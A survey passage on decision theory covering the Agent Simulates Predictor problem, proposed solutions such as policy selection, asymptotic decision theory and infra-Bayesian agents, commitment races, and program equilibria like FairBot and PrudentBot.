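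This suggests classifying problems by what the payoff depends on. In an *action-determined* problem, it depends only on the act and on facts unrelated to the agent's reasoning, such as the weather. In a *decision-determined* problem, it can also depend on what the agent's procedure would choose, including in predictions and hypothetical situations, but not on how the procedure works. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is an example. If a problem's rules destroy any computer that starts to run a particular algorithm, the payoff depends on the algorithm itself.

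Chris Leong, who opened the discussion in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, argued that ASP fails the test because the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are not too complex. An example supports him. One program simply returns "one box". Another runs a very long calculation with no known shortcut and happens to return "one box" too. The predictor can prove what the first will do but not the second, so the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, even though both make the same choice.

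Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which turned out to be essentially equivalent: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. ASP doesn't fit into any of them. This participant agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit, but had not found a suitable class for programs without oracles and considered the question open.

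The problem is arguably fair because the predictor applies one rule to every program, however the program reasons. It fills the box whenever it can prove that the program one-boxes. An agent's reasoning matters only because it can make the agent's choice harder to predict. Every real predictor has limits on what it can foresee, so a definition of fairness that excluded such limits would exclude most predictions anyone could make.

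One contributor described a repeated version in which fairness is easier to defend. The agent and the predictor face ASP many times, and each can see the results of all earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it eventually learns to forecast any agent that follows a regular policy, and its forecasts come to depend only on that policy, not on the agent's source code. However, because the predictor learns from past rounds, the agent has an ordinary reason to one-box now, which is to influence later forecasts. The repeated version therefore doesn't settle what an agent should do if it faces ASP only once.

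A sceptic can weaken the predictor until the problem becomes absurd. Suppose the "predictor" is a single instruction to leave the box empty, with a comment in the code that it does so only because it knows the agent will take both boxes. An agent that one-boxed because of the comment would be making a mistake, since this program leaves the box empty for every agent. LaVictoire's predictor in the second model, by contrast, would fill the box for a program that returns "one box", so its forecast does depend on the agent, even though the agent can calculate it.

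Some participants doubted that the label was worth arguing about. One asked why anyone would define a class of fair problems that excludes ASP if a theory could handle ASP without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected that a theory that did well in ASP would do worse elsewhere. The reply was that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. That agent would still have to recognise ASP before doing the calculation that causes the trouble, and the weak predictor would have to be able to follow its reasoning.

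### A problem built to defeat one algorithm

Even among decision-determined problems, no deterministic algorithm does best in every case. Let XDT be any such algorithm. An agent must press one of two buttons. Before it does, a powerful predictor simulates XDT in the same situation. The button that XDT presses in the simulation pays nothing, and the other pays $1,000.

The payoff depends only on which button the agent presses, because XDT's choice is fixed. An agent that runs XDT always presses the button that pays nothing, while a program built to press the other button always gets $1,000. This is a *diagonal* problem, built by the same method as the program that runs a predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The problem differs from ordinary Newcomb problems because the predictor simulates XDT no matter which agent is choosing.

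Randomising removes the disadvantage here. If XDT presses each button with probability ½, and the simulated run uses its own random numbers, every agent has an even chance of pressing the button that pays, and so averages $500.

This defence fails on a more elaborate problem. The predictor runs many copies of the agent and many copies of XDT, records how often each chooses each option, and penalises the agent if the two records are similar. An agent that runs XDT can avoid the penalty only if its programmer gives it a secret random password, which the agent's copies share but separate runs of XDT do not. The copies can then use the password to choose differently from the other runs. Critics object that hiding a password from the predictor defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Supporters answer that the remaining problems still include Newcomb's problem, and are therefore much more varied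 than the action-determined ones.

ASP is less contrived than these problems. Its definition doesn't need to name an algorithm that the predictor will punish, and Drescher's agent could get the million by following any procedure that one-boxes and is simple enough for the predictor to understand. XDT has no such option in the diagonal problem, because whichever button it presses is the wrong one.

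## Proposed solutions to Agent Simulates Predictor

In ASP, the agent loses the million because the weak predictor can foresee that the agent will finish a certain calculation and then take both boxes. Slepnev credits Vladimir Nesov with the idea that the agent could choose not to simulate the predictor and instead decide quickly, using a small part of its computing power, giving the predictor a chance to work out its choice. Slepnev hoped this would lead to a solution but did not know how to formalise it. Several later proposals try to formalise the idea.

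### Deciding early

Suppose the predictor can run for 1,000 steps and the agent for 1,000,000. For simplicity, assume the predictor needs 100 steps to set up its simulation and one step to simulate each of the agent's steps. The agent spends 500 steps on the problem, then commits to a policy of taking one box whatever it learns later. The predictor sees this commitment after 600 steps, so it fills the box.

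The agent's remaining 999,500 steps don't affect its choice. It could use some of them to simulate the predictor and learn that the box is full, but its code would no longer let it take both boxes. An agent that reconsidered its choice at that point would behave like the original losing agent, and a predictor that understood its code would leave the box empty.

If the agent takes 950 steps to fix its policy, the predictor needs 1,050 and runs out of steps before it finishes. Unless the predictor finds a shorter proof of what the agent will do, it leaves the box empty, and an agent that then takes one box gets nothing. In this example the agent has to recognise what kind of problem it faces, work out which policy is better, and decide by step 900.

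A LessWrong reader tried to design an agent that knows the forecast and still takes one box. The agent searches the environment's code for programs whose output it can prove equals its own, replaces them all with the action it is considering, and calculates the payoff. In ASP it would replace the forecast along with its own choice, so one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Slepnev replied that this seemed equivalent to an older idea of his, in which the agent looks for any function of its action that provably gives the environment's actual payoff. Many functions meet this condition, including one that returns $1,000 for every action. An agent that finds that function first may take both boxes, which makes the function correct. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as agents that act on spurious proofs.

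### Being updateless about computed facts

Deciding early extends UDT from facts the agent observes to facts it computes. An agent is *updateless* about a computed fact if it compares policies using the probabilities it had before the calculation.

Before simulating the predictor, the agent might assign a 95% probability to the box being full if its policy is to one-box, and 5% if its policy is to two-box. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. After the simulation, the agent assigns a probability of either one or zero regardless of its policy, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An updateless agent keeps using the original probabilities, so it one-boxes.

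Computed facts are harder for an agent to set aside than observations. An agent can think about its prior probabilities for as long as it likes before it observes anything, but it has to compute to have sensible probabilities at all, and the same computation may reveal the fact it should not use. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this as one of its two obstacles. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the difficulty in terms of goals. Before an agent knows a mathematical fact, it has to care about what happens if the fact is false. Once it knows the fact, it may stop caring, so learning the fact can change its goals.

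Most attempts to make this precise use logical inductors, defined in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including claims about the outputs of long computations and about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. It works like a betting market in which the prices are the probabilities. Simple programs trade in the market, a proof search gradually settles the bets, and traders that bet badly lose their influence. The guarantees concern the long run and imply almost nothing about how good the early probabilities are.

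### Mennen's use of logical uncertainty

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm for ASP that uses such probabilities directly. The agent calculates its expected utility conditional on each output it might give. As long as it is uncertain about both its choice and the forecast, taking one box is evidence that the box is full, so one-boxing has higher expected utility. The agent has to make this comparison soon enough for the predictor to simulate it.

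A difficulty arises if the predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent, because the agent can then consider it only probable that these axioms are consistent. A reader pointed out that the agent might treat two-boxing as evidence that they are inconsistent. Consider two ways in which it could end up taking both boxes:

- The predictor correctly forecasts two-boxing, and the opaque box is empty.
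- Inconsistent axioms lead the predictor to forecast one-boxing, and the opaque box is full.

Suppose the agent gives the first explanation of two-boxing a probability of 1% and the second, inconsistent axioms, 0.01%. Conditional on two-boxing, the box is probably empty, and two-boxing is worth about $10,900. If the agent is instead so sure it will one-box that it gives the first explanation a probability of one in ten billion, and the second stays at 0.01%, then inconsistent axioms are by far the likelier explanation. Two-boxing now appears to be worth almost $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses a probability conditional on an event that the agent is nearly certain will not happen.

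Mennen had no proof that his algorithm avoids this, and he came to consider the problem more serious than he had first thought. The algorithm seemed to behave reasonably only if the agent did not trust itself too much. He expected this to have terrible consequences when an agent makes several decisions in sequence, because the agent then has to rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the conditional probabilities with some kind of counterfactual but had no coherent way to define one.

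The algorithm would also need changes for problems in which only part of the output has to be predictable. Suppose the agent must choose its boxes and report the result of a long calculation. It has to choose the boxes early to get the million but needs longer to get the calculation right, so it can't settle both at the same time. Mennen suggested that the agent could look for ways to divide its output into pieces and choose each piece separately. It would need a rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computation to use on each, and would have to start early enough for the predictor to follow.

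### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Abram Demski's proposal, set out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), divides the work between an early and a late stage of one logical inductor. Let *n* be the last stage that the agent can reach, and let *f*(*n*) be a much earlier one, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to stage *f*(*n*).
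2. It considers a set of policies. Here a policy is a program that receives all the probabilities of stage *n* and returns an action.
3. For each policy, it uses the early probabilities to calculate the expected utility conditional on adopting that policy, and it selects the policy with the highest value. Occasionally it selects one at random, at times that the early stage cannot predict.
4. It runs the inductor to stage *n*, gives the resulting probabilities to the selected policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

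With logarithms to base 2, rounded down, an agent that can reach stage 1,000,000 selects its policy at stage 19. The inductor may not yet have useful probabilities for statements that mention a number as large as *n*, so the agent evaluates each policy over all the problems that share the same early stage, here every *n* from 524,288 to 1,048,575. This does little harm, because the policy can still use the true *n* when it acts.

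In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor runs an inductor to some stage before *n* and fills the box according to the probability the inductor then gives to one-boxing. LaVictoire's models treated computing power and axiom strength separately. Demski merges them, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger theories. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* models the failure exactly but does not repair it, since the agent with the stronger oracle still takes both boxes. The policy-selecting agent does better if *f*(*n*) is early enough for the predictor to simulate the selection, in which case the agent's best choice is a policy that predictably takes one box.

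The exact policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can one-box slightly more often than that. At 96%, it averages $1,000,000 + 0.04 × $1,000 = $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability of one-boxing in the box, the agent should always one-box, because each percentage point of two-boxing gains $10 and loses $10,000.

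An agent using this method also pays in a counterfactual mugging where the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. If the early stage cannot compute the digit, paying still looks like a good policy, with an expected value of $4,950 under the earlier payoffs. The agent does not pay in *XOR blackmail*, where a reliable predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of these is true: a rare disaster is about to happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. If the disaster has a 1% chance, an agent that refuses receives the letter 1% of the time and never pays, while one that pays receives it 99% of the time and pays each time. Neither policy changes the chance of disaster. An agent that followed EDT after opening the letter would pay, because paying would be evidence that no disaster is coming.

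### The troll bridge

Demski is fairly sure that policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of its random exploration, and the agent then gets 0. It seems that an agent should cross whenever it is not exploring. Demski's proof sketch, which he says is mainly based on a colleague's ideas, suggests that it learns not to:

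1. Suppose the early stage has a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. The policy that looks best at this stage then does not cross.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields 0.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0. The agent can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing yields 0. From then on it crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up.

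The troll bridge problem is very similar to the five-and-ten problem, which policy selection solves. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration teaches the agent that taking the $10 bill yields $10, but exploring the troll bridge destroys it, so the agent's experience confirms the misleading proof.

Choosing a slower-growing *f* only delays the failure, because the early stage eventually finds the proof as long as *f*(*n*) keeps growing. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth favors crossing. Demski replied that this trader loses its money at once if the inductor's probabilities jump to 100% as soon as it proves something. He had not checked the sketch in detail and agreed that someone should.

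### How early is early enough?

Even where policy selection works, its success depends on *f*, and Demski gives no rule for choosing *f*. He calls the method "just a dirty trick" that gives little insight. The agent has to select its policy after its probabilities have become sensible, but before it learns whatever it ought to be updateless about. In the numerical example, it must decide by step 900, but no number is given for when its probabilities become sensible. There may be no moment that satisfies both conditions.

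The right moment to choose a policy also differs between problems. Making *f* grow more slowly lets the agent pay in counterfactual muggings with coins that are easier to predict, but it also makes the agent take more absurd possibilities seriously and slows its progress towards good policies. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. At an early stage, when the agent hasn't yet worked out whether it exists, planting flowers looks like the better policy. If the programmer has already supplied axioms from which the agent can infer that it exists, even the earliest stage may be too late.

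Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and ASPs at the beginning and decide immediately when it finds one. Demski answered that the initial probabilities would be too poor to detect such problems or decide what to do about them. Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to choose how the agent should use stage *f*(*n*). Martín Soto objected that extra stages better protect the agent against learning something too soon but also make its choices depend more on its crudest beliefs.

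Soto thinks that no fully general answer is possible. An agent has poor beliefs at an early stage because it knows too little, but by a late stage it knows too much to be predictable. To choose exactly the right information, it must either have thought about all of it already, which defeats the purpose, or have had the right prior by luck. Soto and Demski conclude that any workable choice has to draw on human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. Soto's argument does not rule out a rule that works well in the situations an agent is likely to meet.

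In 2019, Demski became more doubtful about the whole approach. He still thought that agents should be updateless about what they observe, but being updateless about mathematics no longer seemed to make sense to him, although he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. Deciding early does little harm if "think longer before choosing a policy" is one of the options. But an agent needs fairly good early beliefs to know when to take this option, and logical induction doesn't guarantee them. Demski suggested that an agent might instead *learn* to behave as UDT recommends in the problems that UDT gets right.

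### Asymptotic decision theory

Another approach, described by the LessWrong user Diffractor in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, is to learn how the payoff depends on the agent, which removes the need to choose a stopping point. It uses models called *embedders*, which represent the environment as a function with a gap for the agent and return a payoff for any program put in the gap.

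The agent starts with a finite list of embedders and faces a series of problems. In each round, it puts itself into the gap of every embedder and discards those whose expected payoff differs from the payoff it actually expects. This test is called the *reality filter*. Among the embedders that pass, the agent picks the one whose best strategy has the highest expected payoff, and it follows that strategy. If the payoff is lower than expected, the embedder is less likely to pass the filter in the next round.

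An ordinary agent based on logical induction learns to two-box in ASP. The forecast doesn't follow the agent's exploratory choices, as in the earlier example of exploration in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing appears to gain nothing and the agent gets $1,000 per round. The correct embedder puts the strategy "always take one box" into both the agent's place and the predictor's forecast. Under this embedder, that strategy is worth $1,000,000 and always taking both boxes is worth $1,000, so an agent that learns to use it one-boxes without needing to explore.

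Diffractor lists several weaknesses. The agent does not pay in counterfactual muggings, it optimises each choice separately, and it can use only a finite list of embedders. With an infinite list, its optimism is disastrous. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock. One embedder predicts a reward after the first shock, another after the second, and so on. After every shock, some embedder still predicts that the next press will bring the reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

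Treating the environment as a function also fails in diagonal problems like the one built to defeat XDT. Diffractor's version replaces the two buttons with two boxes, one of which is shiny and worth an extra $10. An agent that takes each box about half the time always misses the $1,000 and averages about $5, while a program that always takes the same box would average about $500 in the same rounds. The unchosen box would have paid more each time, so checking past rounds does not correct the mistake.

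According to the original theorem, the agent would eventually do at least as well as every strategy on its list, but Diffractor found that the proof was wrong. The theorem fails in a simple game where the agent has to match the move of an opponent who randomises with the same probabilities. Always choosing the first move and always choosing the second both yield 1, so the theory's original rule mixes them equally, and the moves then match only half the time. Diffractor proposed a weaker guarantee that excludes environments in which the agent would regret its way of choosing, but left it as a conjecture. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, presents a proof that needs a stricter reality filter and further conditions.

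A commenter who had helped invent the theory suggested handling counterfactual muggings by using a little computing power to choose which agent to imitate and a lot to run that agent. As with policy selection, there is no standard way to decide how much computing power to use for the choice.

### Does repeated play remove the problem?

Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, has questioned whether anyone needs to solve ASP in its original form. She raised the objection about a "predictor" that consists of a single instruction to leave the box empty. She also thinks it is a mistake to study decisions separately from learning. In Newcomb's problem, the agent assumes the predictor behaves in a certain way, and Kosoy asks where that assumption came from. If the agent learned it from experience, it must have met predictors before, and we should study the whole series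 of encounters.

As in the repeated version of ASP described earlier, the agent can then take one box to influence later forecasts. Suppose the predictor always forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 in the next round, so it is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar next round at more than a thousandth of a dollar now.

Demski and Kosoy debated this in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019). They agreed that an agent with almost no concern for the future should two-box if the first prediction is fixed or random. But Demski asked what should happen if the predictor is already reliable in the first round. In his example, the agent and predictor have each other's code and time to think before play begins, and the predictor is a logical inductor that learns from similar cases it works through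 beforehand. An agent that predictably one-boxes then receives more even in the first round, so Demski did not accept that an impatient agent prefers two-boxing.

He raised a similar problem about the last round. An agent that expects no more such problems has no future forecasts to influence, so it takes both boxes, and even a weak predictor can foresee this. If the agent and the predictor both know which round is last, the same reasoning can extend to earlier rounds. The predictor will forecast two-boxing in the last round whatever happens before it, so the agent has no reason to one-box in the round before, and so on back to the first.

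Kosoy replied that an agent with much more computing power could work out the forecast and do the opposite, so we can't assume the predictor is right in the first round. The agent also has to learn that the predictor is reliable. If it learns this by meeting many predictors, it will again learn that one-boxing leads to a full box. Demski answered that the agent could defy the forecast but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. He proposed that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. It could then discover that deciding early gives better results, though perhaps too late.

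Demski was willing to stop requiring solutions to the purely mathematical versions and use versions with learning instead, but he did not want to train an agent many times on every problem. He thought an agent could get much of the necessary practice by thinking. Kosoy did not rule this out, but she wanted a precise criterion of success for it before anyone used it to justify special-purpose algorithms. She found the idea of learning to decide early fairly reasonable and sketched a way to formalise it.

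### Infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy's sketch uses incomplete hypotheses, which describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. They are central to *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory she developed with Alex Appel. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she said the theory's purpose was to analyse learning agents without assuming that the true environment is among their hypotheses. This assumption is especially doubtful when the environment simulates the agent, because an agent can't normally contain a complete model of a world that contains the agent. An earlier AXRP episode (2021) gives such environments as a related problem.

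An agent of this kind judges a policy by the payoff that a hypothesis guarantees, meaning the lowest expected payoff compatible with what the hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy considers a repeated game that is essentially ASP. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and simulates it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that are too expensive for the predictor. If it fails, the forecast may be wrong, and we can suppose that the predictor then leaves the box empty. Two hypotheses matter here:

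- "If I run no expensive programs and take one box, the box will be full." This guarantees $1,000,000.
- "The contents of the box are a certain function of my internal state." This describes the predictor exactly, but it doesn't state what the agent's internal state will be, so it guarantees only the $1,000 from taking both boxes.

Kosoy's agent follows the hypothesis with the better guarantee. If no strategy can exploit the predictor, the agent can do no better than $1,000,000, so it learns to take one box. It may also learn exactly how the predictor works, but it still takes one box because this knowledge offers no better guarantee. The agent does what Nesov suggested, but it learns from experience how much computing is too much.

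The solution requires hypotheses under which running a program can affect the outside world. Kosoy considers this realistic, but she thought the best prior might favour few such effects. The agent also needs enough rounds to learn, so the sketch doesn't cover an agent that meets its only predictor without relevant experience. Counterfactual muggings are harder still, because an agent can hardly learn from experience what it would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Demski had also worried that a learning agent in ASP might settle on two-boxing or never settle at all. While the agent two-boxes, a model that predicts a higher payoff from one-boxing looks attractive, but once it one-boxes, the extra $1,000 makes two-boxing attractive again.

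### Wei Dai's list of open problems

In 2023, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure whether UDT was even on the right track. It had seemed a clear advance at first because it solved several problems at once, but he now thought it had mainly shown that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised. He listed seven problems:

- People seem to have values that refer to themselves, such as caring more about their own future than about a copy's. UDT leaves such values out, and an agent that has them may want to change them.
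- Agents may race to commit first, even in the order of their calculations, and the obvious ways of being updateless about mathematics do not clearly work.
- UDT turns disagreements about credences, like those over the absent-minded driver, into differences in preferences. Dai was unsure whether this is right or where the preferences would come from.
- A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
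- Games between UDT agents are more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with.
- UDT assumes that an agent knows its own source code, which people do not.
- Nobody has settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether conditional probabilities could replace them.

The fourth problem drew the most replies. Suppose 99% of a population follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and they are paired at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from Dorothea and Theodora's game, UDT agents do best to cooperate, because otherwise nearly everyone would defect and get 2. They average 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The CDT agents defect and average 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2 = 4.97, so they have no reason to switch to UDT.

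Some commenters thought that the advantage comes from belonging to a minority. If everyone followed UDT but 1% lived in red rooms and the rest in blue ones, those in red rooms might also be able to defect while the majority kept cooperating. Dai pointed out that a minority of UDT agents gains no such advantage among CDT agents, because the CDT majority defects. Others considered the case harmless, since anyone does well if others wrongly believe that their choices are linked. Dai answered that nobody in the example is deceived, because everyone knows the proportions.

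Kosoy disputed that the problems were wide open and argued that they all reduce to two questions in infra-Bayesian theory. The first concerns a condition called monotonicity, which has strange implications for human values. One way to accept it is to hold that experiences worse than death don't matter, a view Kosoy strongly dislikes. The second concerns an unpublished model of bargaining in which agents start with high demands and gradually lower them. She first claimed that such agents reach outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, but she corrected this during the discussion because agents that lower their demands at very different speeds can still end up defecting.

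Dai continued to describe most of the problems as wide open. In his experience, a philosophical approach that seems close to success often runs into new difficulties, and he noted that some people who had studied Kosoy's work in detail were less optimistic about it. Soto reported in the same discussion that he and Demski had spent several months formalising updatelessness about mathematics with logical inductors. They had already encountered some of the problems on the list, including races to commit and the choice between conditional probabilities and counterfactuals, and they later shared a rough work-in-progress report. LessWrong's index page for Agent Simulates Predictor is still a stub, and the posts at the top of its list are from 2018 or earlier.

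## Two players who simulate each other

The predictor in ASP has no payoff of its own. When the weaker player also stands to gain money, it can bargain, and the stronger player's ability to predict it may become a disadvantage. The simplest case is Slepnev's number-naming game, which one LessWrong contributor considered the origin of ASP. A human and a UDT agent each name a number, and each is paid the number they named only if the two add up to 10 or less. The human names 9, and the UDT agent, foreseeing this, names 1.

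Once the human's number *x* is fixed, the agent's best answer is 10 − *x*. A human who knows this can choose the split. He stops at 9 because if he demanded 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it named, so it would have no reason to name 0. Economists call a player in his position the *leader* because the other player responds to his choice, though he doesn't have to act first in time.

Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. But prediction harms this agent only because the human knows that it will accept whatever it predicts. If the agent were known to name 5 whatever it predicted, the human would do best to name 5 too.

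### The race to commit

The agent could therefore try to become the leader by committing to a number before it simulates the human. If it commits to 9 and the human finds out before choosing, he should name 1. But the human can reason the same way and commit to 9 before thinking about the agent. The numbers then add up to 18, so both players get nothing.

In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called such situations *commitment races*. Each side wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, because once it knows, its best response may be to give in. The order in which the two sides consider each other matters, and it can differ from the order in which they commit. For example, a player who commits on Tuesday without having considered the other's Monday commitment has not given in to it. The incentive to commit early also encourages players to commit before thinking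 carefully, which may lead to bad commitments.

Deciding early solved ASP in the simple numerical example because the predictor gained nothing by deciding first. In the number-naming game, both players gain by deciding early, so giving both the same advice can lead to conflict.

A more moderate remedy is to commit to a rule for responding to unfair demands. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, mentions the idea in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). A player can stay somewhat cooperative towards someone who claims too much, but punish them enough that they gain nothing by it. Suppose the agent considers 5 each fair. When it foresees a 9, it names 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise names 5. The human then averages 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than he would get by naming 5. The agent averages only 55 cents against a human who names 9 anyway, but a human who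 knows the rule has no reason to name 9.

This rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the human demands $6 because he believes it is his fair share, the agent can accept with probability 0.83. The human then averages $4.98 and the agent $3.32, so together they lose an average of $1.70 of the $10, whereas they would lose all of it if the agent always refused. However, the rule deters only a human who takes it into account. If he has already committed to demanding $9 without considering how the agent would respond, the rule only makes both players poorer.

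A player could also make its commitment conditional on the other player's, for example "I will name 5 if your rule is to do the same". To follow this rule, the player has to examine the other's rule, which is possible if both players are programs.

### Comparing source code

In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of how language models play program games, uses the traditional payoffs:

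| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Without access to source code, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1. An obvious program for the new game runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. This would work if only one player used it and the other knew, since the other player would then get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither halts. The same regress occurs when an agent tries to simulate itself completely.

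The oldest solution avoids simulation. R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). Against CliqueBot, a player gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

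The same method can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem* showing that programs that compare code can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure if the others tried to punish them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means at least 1 each. Suppose one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. The first averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and the second averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects against any code that doesn't match the agreed pair.

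Access to source code doesn't rule out mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every equilibrium of the original game survives if each player submits a program that ignores its input and always takes the equilibrium action. Two programs that always defect are therefore also in equilibrium. Conditional commitments make more agreements enforceable, but they don't end the race to commit, because the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria and may disagree about which.

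CliqueBot also defects against equivalent programs that are written differently. Two players who intend the same thing will defect against each other if one adds a space, or writes "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Howard's version was in the programming language BASIC and McAfee's was in the notation of mathematical logic, so the two would not have cooperated. A programmer could include a list of acceptable opponents, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that any two programs would still cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other.

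Looser checks of the text are easy to exploit. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament around 2014 in which some programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. Their *FairBot* cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

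Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. Each looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem implies that both find one. The same theorem explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. The first program's code implies that if PA proves B, then A is true. The second program's code implies that if PA proves A, then B is true.
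2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately. By step 1, both are then true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves A and B, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft in 2012. A self-fulfilling proof led the five-and-ten agent to take the worse bill, but here it leads to the better outcome. The difference comes entirely from what the programmer tells the program to look for. Oesterheld explains that two programs that look for a proof of the opponent's *defection*, and defect when they find one, will defect against each other for the same reason.

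The argument works even if the FairBots have different code or use different formal theories, as long as the theories have enough in common to support the proof. It also works for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the two programs' limits can differ.

A simpler program looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the opponent will too. When the opponent is a copy of the program, the proof is immediate and doesn't need Löb's theorem, because both halves of the statement are the same.

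FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. LaVictoire and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose *PrudentBot*, which requires two proofs before it cooperates. The first is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second is a proof, in PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

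The second test needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA would prove this if it were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the worry that it is mean to exploit an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, he is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks he should cooperate by spreading the virus.

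Oesterheld is less sure that defecting against CooperateBot is right when a strategic opponent wrote it. Suppose the opponent randomly submits one program from a series. The first is CooperateBot. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot may then be inside a simulation run by the second program, which will reward it for cooperating or punish it for defecting. Defecting would gain 2 if the game is real, but may lose more if it is simulated. Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on how likely the game is to be a simulation, as in Newcomb's problem when the predictor uses a simulation.

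The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the opponent's code instead. This would let a program respond to code that it can't analyse formally, but it loses FairBot's guarantee, because a model that misreads an opponent can cooperate with a defector.

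### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returns to simulation and removes the regress. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

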